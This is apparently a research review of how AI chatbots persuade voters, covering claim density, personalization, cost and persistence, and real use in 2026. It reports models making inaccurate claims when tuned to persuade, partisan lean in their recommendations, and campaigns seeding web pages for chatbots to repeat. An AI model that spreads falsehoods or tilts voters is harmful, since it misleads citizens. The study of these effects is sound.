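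Whether AI "matches humans" at persuasion also depends on which humans it is compared with. AI led random members of the public by 8.2 points but coached debaters by only half as much. A model with an effect of 8.6 points, like the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, might have beaten the public easily and tied with the debaters. This assumes that effects from the 2025 and 2026 experiments are comparable, which is only roughly true because the issues and control groups differed.

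### The claim-density account

The leading explanation for AI's advantage is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims (such as "rents rose by 8% last year") a persuader makes in one conversation. On this account, AI persuades because it can produce many relevant claims quickly.

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Prompts that led to more claims tended to be more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Choosing among candidate replies increased the number of claims the open Llama models made and clearly made them more persuasive. Both effects were smaller for commercial models.

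The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested the idea more directly by making some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write messages about as long as the debaters'. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models kept writing more or fewer words than their instructions asked for. The researchers dealt with this by giving each model a new target every day:

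*target = (E − p · M) / (1 − p)*

Here E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of conversations already collected. Suppose they want an average of 51 words, and the first 40% of conversations have averaged 60. The target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, which is 45 words. The method worked fairly well, with a final average of 55 words.

The constrained AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, leaving it level with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7). Conversations lasted almost as many turns as before, so shorter conversations don't explain the fall.

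The changes in people's ratings of their partner fit the account. When the AI was constrained, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how understood people felt and how much they had enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points, and the AI seemed more human than it did without the constraint.

In a linear fit across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the average persuasive effect (an R-squared of 0.89). The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. The researchers also tested whether AI persuades by sounding more certain, but found that it used fewer words of strong conviction than people did.

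Nobody knows yet why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that long, fast messages leave people less opportunity to think of objections.

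### How far the account holds

The R-squared of 0.89 describes 13 averages, each taken over hundreds or thousands of conversations, and averaging removes nearly all the differences between individuals. If, for example, the 13 averages typically differed by 3 points and individuals within a group by 20, even a perfect prediction of the averages would explain only about 2% of the variation between individuals. The R-squared is therefore very weak evidence about whether a given voter will change her mind after hearing 37 claims.

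Thirteen points is also a small sample, and only four of them are groups of people, because the canvassers were in a separate study. The better-prepared groups probably differed in more than the number of facts they used. The 2025 evidence has a similar weakness. Across its eight prompts, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, with a margin of error from 0.09 to 0.99.

The speed-and-length experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the constraint at random. But it changed the length of messages, the delay before them and the number of claims all at once. A 92-second wait might irritate people or let their attention wander, and a short message has less room for explanation as well as for facts. To isolate the effect of the claims, an experiment would have to keep length and speed the same and vary only the number of facts.

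The number of claims doesn't easily explain why the debaters tied with the constrained AI. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made between four and five. The constrained AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. On the study's logarithmic scale for claims, going from 4.6 to 12 is almost as big a step as going from 12 to 37, which was supposed to be worth 4.2 points. The debaters must have done something else well or chosen their claims better. The study's own analysis weakly supports this. With the constrained AI included, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though this could be chance.

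The results from Chen and colleagues conflict most directly with the claim-density account. When they told models to use information, Claude and Grok generally became more persuasive, but GPT-5 became much less persuasive. It persuaded 20.4% of people with a plain prompt and only 11.0% with the information prompt. GPT-4.1 showed a smaller drop in the earlier experiment.

GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies that another model had identified in a sample of them. Citing explicit sources and numbers had almost no association with how much people's views shifted. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person sign a petition or phone a state representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 used these most under the plain prompt. Rebutting the person's arguments was associated with smaller shifts.

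The result for calls to action is weak evidence, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has already changed their mind. Rebuttals have the opposite problem, because a chatbot rebuts stubborn people more often. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these associations may not be causal. They also rated how prominent the sources and numbers were, which is different from counting claims, and GPT-5 may make plenty of claims without being told to. The fall in GPT-5's persuasiveness is stronger evidence, because the prompts were assigned at random. It suggests that telling a model to use more facts can make it less persuasive, at least for some models, even if facts are a large part of why AI persuades.

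### The dispute over personalization

Many people expect AI to persuade by tailoring its message to each person, which is called microtargeting. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) gives reasons to take this seriously. Microtargeting has worked in a variety of settings, but its main limits have been the work of profiling people and writing each a separate message, and the lack of dialogue. Language models could remove all of these limits.

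Sceptics argue that tailoring only helps if different people respond to different messages. Suppose half of all voters respond best to an argument about cost and half to one about fairness. If each argument moves the voters who respond best to it by 12 points and the rest by 8, sending everyone the same argument moves them 10 points on average, and perfect targeting moves them 12. If the figures are 10.4 and 9.6 instead, perfect targeting adds only 0.4 points.

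Personalizing messages has added little to their measured persuasive effect. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing. They put the person's initial rating and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal data such as age, gender, education and party, and gave such data to the model that chose among replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

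Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from interactive messages, but Hackenburg and colleagues, using a much bigger sample, found a large one. A null result from a smaller study may therefore mean only that it had too few participants to detect the effect. However, the larger study measured the effect of personalization precisely and found that it was small.

These experiments measured what a profile of the person adds to a conversation, which seems to be very little. They did not measure how much a chatbot gains from adapting as it goes, because the chatbots without personal data could adapt too. If someone said she was worried about her son's school, the chatbot could respond to that with or without a profile of her. This may be part of why conversations are more persuasive than fixed messages. A profile built from years of someone's messages or purchases might also add more than a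 dozen survey answers, but none of these studies tested one.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims that AI models made in their 2025 persuasion experiments. On a scale from 0 to 100, 81% of the claims scored above 50. To check the scoring, two professional fact-checkers rated 198 of the models' messages, and their scores correlated well with the scoring model's (0.84). All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence that the scoring is accurate for other models.

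The settings that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Under the information prompt, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. That version's share of accurate claims was also about 13 percentage points lower than that of its less persuasive predecessor. In the 500 conversations that used the settings most likely to persuade, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. One plausible reason is that a model asked for many facts runs out of accurate ones.

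The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. When the researchers told one Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Training Llama models to imitate successful conversations also raised their share of accurate claims by about 5 percentage points without changing how persuasive they were.

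The 2026 experiments suggest that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one. The number of accurate claims predicted a group's persuasive effect less well than the total number of claims (an R-squared of 0.75 instead of 0.89), though the difference is uncertain because it is based on only 13 averages. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with people's sense of having learned a lot.

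Telling a model to be truthful does not fully prevent inaccurate claims. In the election study, Lin and colleagues found them in all three countries, with more from models that advocated right-wing candidates. Two commentators quoted by Nature Asia note that the models made these claims despite explicit instructions to stay truthful. In the 2026 experiments, listeners were also poor at detecting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener thought their partner had lied or made things up.

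## From one conversation to a whole electorate

Researchers paid the people in these experiments to talk to a chatbot, but in a real campaign most voters would never open it. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller split persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. Chen and colleagues built their 2025 framework on these steps because earlier research on AI had measured almost only acceptance.

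### A formula for the net shift

A rough estimate of the change across an electorate multiplies four quantities and subtracts a fifth:

*net shift = reach × engagement × effect × persistence − opposing shift*

Reach is the share of the electorate that sees an invitation to talk to the chatbot, and engagement is the share of those people who then talk to it. Together they make up Zaller's receiving step. A campaign can estimate both from the records of the platform where it advertises, although platforms count accounts, some of which belong to people who cannot vote.

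The effect term, which covers acceptance, is the persuasive effect that researchers measure in a randomised experiment immediately after a conversation. The net shift has the same unit as this effect, either scale points or the share of supporters. Persistence is the fraction of the effect still present on the day that matters, such as polling day. Researchers estimate it by surveying the same people again. The opposing shift is the shift that rival campaigns achieve, and it depends on their own reach, engagement, effect and persistence.

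Chen and colleagues provide real numbers for most of these terms. They bought advertisements on Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, and offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot about college tuition for immigrants. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 typed at least two messages, so engagement was 0.88%. In the survey experiment, the chatbot had raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 of those points remained five weeks later, which is a persistence of 38%. If a campaign showed the same advertisement to half of all American adults, and nobody opposed it, the net shift would be

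*0.5 × 0.0088 × 13 × 0.38 = 0.022 percentage points*

That is about 57,000 people, or one adult in 4,500. The experiment measured support for a tuition policy rather than voting, although Chen and colleagues call the 57,000 "votes".

The multiplication assumes that people who respond to an advertisement are as persuadable as people who sign up for surveys, but those who click on a campaign's chatbot may already agree with the campaign. The formula also leaves out anyone who hears the argument second-hand.

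Sometimes researchers have to work backwards, because they can see that opinion changed in a population but not how far the message moved each person who received it. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric that assigns blame, does this with a formula from the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow:

*persuasion rate = (yₜ − y꜀) / (r × (eₜ − e꜀)) × 1 / (1 − y₀)*

Here yₜ and y꜀ are the shares of people who act or think as the persuader wants in the places with and without the campaign, and eₜ and e꜀ are the shares exposed in each. The reach parameter r allows for the possibility that only some of the people counted as exposed could have received the message. The share who would have agreed anyway is y₀, and dividing by 1 − y₀ limits the calculation to people who still had to be persuaded.

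Suppose 10% of a town talks to a chatbot during a campaign for a bus lane, and 41% of the town supports the lane afterward, compared with 40% of a similar town that had no campaign. With r set to 1, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / 0.10 × 1 / 0.60, or about 17%. If only 5% had talked to the chatbot, the same one-point difference would imply a rate of 33%. The persuasion rate is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of exposure. *Blameocracy* gives a persuasion rate of 0.94% for donations if the rhetoric could have reached everyone, and about 9.45% if it could have reached a tenth of them.

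Reach and engagement also vary far more than persuasiveness does. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones. This fits the experiments with human persuaders, in which AI was less than three times as persuasive as random members of the public. A rival who was only as persuasive as those people would have matched AI's total effect by reaching three times as large an audience.

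### What a persuaded voter costs

Reaching people costs money, so Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with advertisements by the cost of each lasting supporter. Their first Meta campaign, in February 2025, offered no payment. It cost $199.74 and reached 14,523 accounts, producing 650 clicks and 55 conversations in which the user typed at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.63 in advertising plus about 5 cents to run the model, or $3.68 in total. If a conversation raises lasting support by 5 percentage points, gaining one lasting supporter takes 20 conversations and costs about $74.

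The other ways of finding people looked cheaper. The campaign that paid $1 per person cost $53 per supporter, but that includes people who typed only one message. Excluding them would raise the figure to about $73. In 59% of the paid conversations, the user typed nothing. Recruiting people through Prolific cost $48 per supporter, but Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters.

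For comparison, the researchers priced an unskippable YouTube video advertisement. Campaign professionals told them that these had recently cost about $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents per view. In the survey experiment, a video had the same lasting effect as the chatbot, 5 points. But participants were told to watch carefully, which viewers at home may not do. The researchers therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would remain one day after viewing in a real YouTube campaign. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%.

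Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1%. This reduces the lasting effect of the video to 0.05 points and gives a cost of $100 per supporter. They made no such reduction for the chatbot and assumed that it would keep 100% of its laboratory effect, although they acknowledge that this could overstate how well it works. Applying the same reduction to both gives a very different comparison:

| Share of the laboratory effect that survives in a real campaign | Cost per supporter, video | Cost per supporter, chatbot |
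|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $74 |
| 60% (highest expert answer) | $1.70 | $123 |
| 14% (median expert answer) | $7 | $526 |
| 1% (lowest expert answer) | $100 | $7,360 |

The published comparison is between the $100 in the bottom row and the $74 in the top row. Within any single row, the video is about 74 times cheaper than the conversation. The two had equal effects in the experiment, so the difference comes entirely from their prices, which are 5 cents per view and $3.68 per conversation.

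The chatbot's effect should probably be reduced less than the video's, because someone who clicks on an advertisement and types a reply is paying attention, at least for a moment, while a video can play with no one watching. However, if videos keep 14% of their effect, the chatbot would cost ten times as much even if it kept all of its own. If videos keep only 1%, the chatbot would have to keep at least 74% to be cheaper. That seems unlikely, since Chen and colleagues compared the transcripts and found that people recruited on Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited on Meta. The claim that chatbots were already cheaper than advertisements is therefore weak.

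Smaller problems affect both sides of the comparison. The video's 5-point effect came from a three-minute film of a teacher, much longer than a normal advertisement. But the experts' answers already allowed for a day of fading, and the researchers applied the lowest answer to an effect that had faded for five weeks, so they counted some of the fading twice. Google's own price range was $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, which would reduce the video's cost to between $5 and $16 per supporter even at 1%. The 13 and 5 points are also closer to the average of three survey questions than to the result for the tuition question, which is how the text presents them. A supplementary table shows that the effect on that question fell from 15.5 points to 6.9, which would reduce the chatbot's cost from $74 to about $53 and the video's by a similar proportion.

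These estimates used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and the second experiment used one from early 2025. In their 2026 benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that newer models raised support on the tuition question about one and a half times as much as an advertisement did. If the same advantage lasted, each supporter gained through a chatbot would cost about $49 instead of $74, a small change next to a 74-fold difference in price. Cheaper computing would help even less, since running the model accounted for 5 cents of the $3.68. Chen and colleagues did not re-estimate the cost of exposure in the 2026 benchmark, and there seems to be no later estimate that includes it.

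Cost estimates that leave out exposure can make AI persuasion look almost free. *Tailored Truths* (2025) estimates that debating everyone in a town of 50,000 people, a size that 96% of American towns do not exceed, would cost about $50 if they could all be reached online. At $3.68 each, the conversations would cost $184,000. Most would also never happen, because at the rate of the unpaid Meta campaign, an advertisement shown to all 50,000 people would start about 190 conversations and gain nine or ten lasting supporters. Turnout in local council elections is only about 15%, so ten votes might occasionally matter.

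The costs are much lower for someone who already has an audience. A company whose assistant people open every day does not have to buy their attention, so each conversation costs it close to the 5 cents for running the model. That is the price of one YouTube view, so the chatbot column in the table would match the video column.

### Why ordinary campaigns do so little

Chen and colleagues defended the 1% figure by pointing out how little real campaigns usually achieve. They cited a 2018 review of 49 field experiments by Broockman and Kalla, one of Chen's co-authors, which found that campaign contact has minimal persuasive effects in general elections. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck also found small effects from advertising, regardless of the message, sender or audience, in 59 randomised experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign.

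AI won't necessarily fail in the same way, because a long conversation is a different treatment from a leaflet. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 study that extended conversations by human canvassers have durably changed political attitudes in field experiments. They also expect people's existing opinions and limited attention to politics to remain obstacles. Their AI needed a median of 14 minutes of typing from each person, and a campaign would struggle to get that from someone it wasn't paying.

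Existing opinions matter most when voters choose between well-known candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations in the election study moved support for a candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. This is much less than the 9 or 10 points typical of AI conversations about single policies. An estimate for a presidential election should use the smaller figure.

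### How long the change lasts

Every research team that surveyed people again found that some of the effect had survived and that a large part had gone.

| Study | What people received | Time until the later survey | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Chatbot on immigration | Five weeks | 57% |
| The same study | Three-minute video | Five weeks | 56% |
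| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o on British policies | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Chatbots on candidates | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | AI on British policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| The same study | Human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

The percentages for Chen and colleagues come from their index of three immigration questions. On the tuition question alone, the gain in supporters fell to 45% of its original size. The studies used different issues, models and participants, so a difference of ten or twenty percentage points between rows may not mean much.

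The 2026 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues covers the longest period. Among the people who returned, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero, and the AI's lead over them shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. In the charity study, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants donated.

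The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. The researchers had reason to expect its effect to fade faster, because attitudes adopted without much thought tend to last less well, and the AI's rapid messages may leave people little time to think.

Effects seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months and practically nothing after ten. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% remained. Research on other media shows a similar pattern. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) showed people short articles or clips in the style of partisan American news channels and found that some effects lasted about a week. They also describe earlier work in which effects fell by about half over ten days and then stayed at that level for up to a month. But in other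 studies, such as those on campaign advertising and information about climate change, nearly all of the effect disappeared quickly.

Timing therefore matters to a campaign. A conversation in January might add a point or two to a vote in November, while one in the last week might keep most of its immediate effect. Nobody has published a daily record of how AI persuasion fades, so campaigns can only guess at the best date for a last-minute effort.

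Persistence also overlaps with the opposing shift in the formula. During the five weeks before the second survey, participants read the news, argued with relatives and saw other people's advertisements. Opposing messages from these sources probably caused some of the fading, so subtracting their effect again would count it twice. The opposing shift should therefore include only the effect of what rivals do in response to the campaign.

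### Talking to people more than once

The effect of a single conversation is a poor guide to the effect of a chatbot that someone uses every week, because repetition could make up for fading. Suppose a monthly conversation always adds 10 points, and 40% of the total effect survives until the next one. The total would reach 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, then level off just below 17. It would fall to about 7 before each new conversation. On these assumptions, repetition maintains a moderate shift but doesn't keep increasing it.

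Later conversations may add less than the first. Baum and colleagues review experiments in which a second dose of partisan news had a smaller effect than the first, or none. People may have already heard the argument, or they may meet opposing arguments in between. Repetition can even backfire. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Those with an unfavourable view of scientific authority found the messages increasingly tiring to read and became less likely to support measures against climate change, while those with a favourable view became more likely to support them.

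Conversations could also become more persuasive over time, as users come to trust a chatbot or feel attached to it. Chen and colleagues think this is very likely. None of the AI experiments described here tested it, and doing so would require months of contact with the same people.

Baum and colleagues tried to measure how the effects of news articles accumulate and concluded that a proper test would need an unrealistic number of participants. Researchers have to detect the extra effect of a second exposure, which is a small part of an already small effect. AI conversations should be easier to study because their immediate effects are larger, and larger effects can be detected with far fewer participants.

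### When both sides have chatbots

The election study by Lin and colleagues gives some idea of how much two opposing campaigns might cancel each other out. In the American experiment, the share of people who said they would vote for a candidate rose after a conversation with a chatbot that supported that candidate, by 2.1 percentage points for Kamala Harris and 1.4 for Donald Trump. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre when the chatbots were free to use facts. These figures are changes from before to after a conversation, not differences from a control group.

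If both American campaigns had reached equal numbers of similar voters, Harris would have kept an advantage of 0.7 points among the people reached, which is well within the margin of error. Two equally matched campaigns could therefore spend a lot of money and leave the result almost unchanged. This assumes that their effects offset each other when the same voter talks to both chatbots, which the experiment didn't test because each participant talked to a chatbot for only one side.

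Effects on turnout don't cancel in the same way. The pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris supporters' by 2.4 points. Neither had a clear effect on how likely the other candidate's supporters said they were to vote. Opposing chatbots might therefore raise turnout on both sides. However, the Canadian experiment found no clear overall effect on turnout, and people often say they will vote and then don't.

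A campaign can also attack the credibility of the other side's chatbot instead of rebutting its arguments. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people led to see a chatbot as biased rated it less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations in the stronger version of the treatment. They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (0.20 standard deviations). In the formula, such an attack reduces both the effect and future engagement. But trust in AI chatbots in general also fell slightly, so a party that tried this might damage its own chatbot.

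Opposing campaigns do not cancel each other out whenever one side has more money, a better model or a larger audience. Hackenburg and colleagues add that equal access to models would not remove every advantage, because the companies that supply them could decide which positions their systems will argue for. Two campaigns that use the same model depend on its developer to let it argue equally well for both.

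### One assistant for everyone

The opposing shift may be close to zero when the persuader is a general assistant that much of the electorate uses. Suppose each of 1,000 canvassers has a lean that shifts voters by about 5 points, in a random direction. These leans would mostly cancel, leaving an average shift of about 0.16 points (5 divided by the square root of 1,000). If the same voters all talked to one model with a 5-point lean, the average shift would be 5 points, however many voters there were.

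In a hypothetical referendum, 30% of voters use the same assistant, a third of them ask it about the question, and its answers raise support for one side by 2 percentage points among those who ask. If that effect lasts until polling day, the net shift is 0.3 × 0.33 × 2, or about 0.2 points. That would change the result only in a very close referendum. But it is about nine times the shift from advertising a chatbot to half of all American adults, and it requires no advertising. A rival campaign could not easily offset the shift, because the campaign would have to pay to reach the same voters.

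The 2-point figure is invented. Most of the measured effects come from chatbots instructed to persuade, and an assistant that only answers a question may change people's opinions much less. Competing assistants could also lean in different directions and partly cancel each other out, but not if they all learned the same lean from similar training data.

An assistant could influence voters and still produce a net shift of zero. If it agreed with whatever each user already believed, people on the left might move further left and people on the right further right by the same amount. The average would stay the same while the electorate became more divided. To detect this, researchers would have to report the shift separately for each side, or measure how far apart the two sides are before and after people use the assistant.

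## AI persuasion in real use

Outside paid experiments, researchers have mostly measured reach (how many people used a system) or content (what it told them). Effects on users' views are much harder to observe, because users choose whether to ask a chatbot about an election.

### How many voters ask

In mid-October 2026, shortly before the US midterms, 8% of American adults said they were using AI chatbots to find election information. The figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a survey of 5,273 people. Most of these users wanted to know where the candidates stood (76%) or whether something they had heard was true (71%). Fewer wanted suggestions on how to vote (40%, or about 3% of all adults).

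AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports a much higher figure from the nonpartisan National Conference on Citizenship, whose survey found that two in five Americans had used AI tools to search for election information. The wording probably explains much of the gap. Pew asked about chatbots and this year's elections, while "AI tools" could include the AI summaries that appear above search results. About 65% of Americans see these summaries at least sometimes, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy.

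European figures are also higher when the question is about information rather than advice. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that nearly 5% of British voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the local elections of May 2026, and that one in seven were open to it. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to get voting advice from a chatbot before the parliamentary election of October 2025. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) estimated that up to 13% of eligible British voters had used AI for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election.

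In the previous section's hypothetical referendum, 10% of voters asked an assistant about the question. Pew's 8% is close, but it includes people who only wanted to find their polling station. Chatbots are also still a minor source of election news. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026), 1% of adults named chatbots as their main source for the results, compared with 29% for television.

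A few voters rely heavily on chatbots. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. When he asked about immigration, ChatGPT listed several things the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito, had supported. It found less about her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and said so. An answer like this can help or hurt the better-known candidate even if every sentence in it is true and fair.

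### What the chatbots told them

In October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots by giving them the opinions of invented voters and asking which party fitted best. Two of the 15 parties, the radical-right PVV and the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA, came first in 56% of the answers. An even spread would have given the two about 13% combined. One chatbot chose them more than 80% of the time. The Christian Democrats, a party near the centre, hardly ever came first, even for invented voters who shared their positions. Erikson describes the result as an inaccurate, highly polarised picture of Dutch politics.

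The tests show what the chatbots recommended, but not whether anyone followed the advice. Both favoured parties lost seats in the election that month, and nobody knows how they would have done without the chatbots. In a follow-up before the municipal elections of March 2026, the authority found that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. Erikson attributes this to a lack of information about local parties. Chatbots can therefore favour some parties because others get little news coverage, even if nobody intended it.

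In the United States, tests of how often chatbots recommend a candidate gave very different results. A Princeton team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. A browser extension sent the team's questions through the participants' own accounts, so the answers came from ChatGPT as they normally used it, including its memory of earlier conversations. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes a repeat of the test with 167 users about a week after the election. Yale researchers instead let about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly talk to one of four systems in their own way, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study").

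| Test | What the user had revealed | How often the chatbot recommended a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton, before the vote | One priority, such as the cost of living | ChatGPT 0.3% |
| Princeton, after the vote | One priority, with the question in the past tense | ChatGPT 5.5% |
| Yale, before the vote | Nothing about their views | Grok 14%, the others less regularly |
| Yale, before the vote | Their political views | ChatGPT 79%, Claude 40%, Grok and Gemini in between |

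The length of the conversation probably explains most of the difference. The Princeton extension sent single, fixed questions, while the Yale participants could explain themselves and ask again. Reporters got a similar result in manual tests for NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). They posed as three New York voters, and all five chatbots they tried refused at first to recommend anyone. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked again, every chatbot except Gemini produced a list of candidates, a change that an audit will miss if it asks each question only once.

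Recommending candidates isn't always persuasion. If a voter says that abortion rights matter most to her and a chatbot lists candidates who support them, it has done roughly what an online voting guide does. Recommendations become a concern for public opinion when their errors consistently favour one side, as they did in the Dutch tests. The Yale researchers did not examine whether the recommendations were accurate or biased. In the Princeton follow-up, most of the 34 recommendations favoured Democrats, but the example questions were about childcare costs and corporate corruption, which may suit Democratic platforms better. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, developer versions of the models favour one party far more strongly when forced to name one candidate, with Grok choosing Republicans in 92% of answers and an OpenAI model choosing Democrats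 in 97%.

The Princeton team also tested whether ChatGPT's answers lean towards the politics of the person asking. Each participant's account received every question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two other AI models then rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), without being told whether memory was on. Before the election, memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on that scale. In 19% of comparisons, switching memory on brought the answer a full point or more towards the user's party, while in 14% it pushed the answer just as far in the other direction. After the election, the shift was 0.08 standard deviations and might have been due to chance. Memory therefore seems to tilt ChatGPT's political answers only slightly towards the user's party. The team did not measure whether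 the answers changed anyone's mind.

Factual errors could affect votes too. NPR also describes a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which 5.1% of chatbot answers contained a clear factual error. AFP reports that the start-up Forum AI found at least one error in almost 40% of answers. The two groups tested different questions and systems and may have counted errors differently, so neither figure is a general error rate. Some errors could prevent people from voting without changing their opinions. In Forum AI's test, for example, Gemini gave a deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania that was a week too late.

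### Campaigns that text back

Campaign chatbots in 2026 worked largely by text message. A person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the software takes over if the voter replies, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). One vendor, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and roughly 50 by July 2026. Another, Vector Political, reports a reply rate of 5% to 10% and says 10% to 20% of those who engage exchange ten or more texts.

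By then Vector had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. That rate is close to the 0.88% engagement that Chen and colleagues got from a paid Facebook advertisement, though their figure counts people rather than texts. If 25,000 conversations each raised support for a candidate by 2 percentage points, roughly the effect of the pro-Harris chatbot in the election study by Lin and colleagues, the gain would be about 500 voters across all of Vector's clients. Most of that gain would fade within a month.

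The real number could be higher or lower. The figures come from a company that sells the service, and many of the conversations may not have been attempts to persuade. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes bots that record what voters care about and only sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS he was "personally pretty against AI" but used it to make people feel listened to.

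Reply rates can't show persuasion, since many of those who reply may already support the candidate. Campaigns could test these texts quite easily by withholding them from a random tenth of their phone list, then surveying both groups about the candidate. They could measure turnout without a survey, since American voter files record who voted.

### Getting into the answers

Campaigns can also try to influence the chatbots that voters already use. Chatbots often search the web before they answer, so a campaign can write pages for them to find and repeat, a practice called generative engine optimization. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a nonprofit, told NPR that an answer about a candidate may simply reflect "who worked hardest to get into it."

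Sometimes a campaign only wants chatbots to mention its candidate. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes CampSight, a system that the liberal-leaning group Run for Something built to track what chatbots say about its candidates. One candidate was running for the board of a transit district near Denver, and the chatbots seemed to have no information about the race. He got profiles on the election website Ballotpedia for himself and his opponents, so that the site would list the race. This probably left voters better informed, and it gave his opponents the same help.

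Innovating for the Public Good found that chatbots generally cited less trustworthy sources when asked about opponents' accusations against a candidate. Few reliable pages may exist about a new accusation, so whoever writes about it first could strongly influence the chatbot's answer.

The sources ChatGPT cited also changed after the midterms. CITP Blog reports that before the vote, 78% of its answers to voting-advice questions cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose voting information OpenAI had built into the product. A week after the vote, none did. OpenAI can evidently change which sources ChatGPT's answers draw on, and such a change probably matters more than anything a single campaign writes.

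### Covert operations

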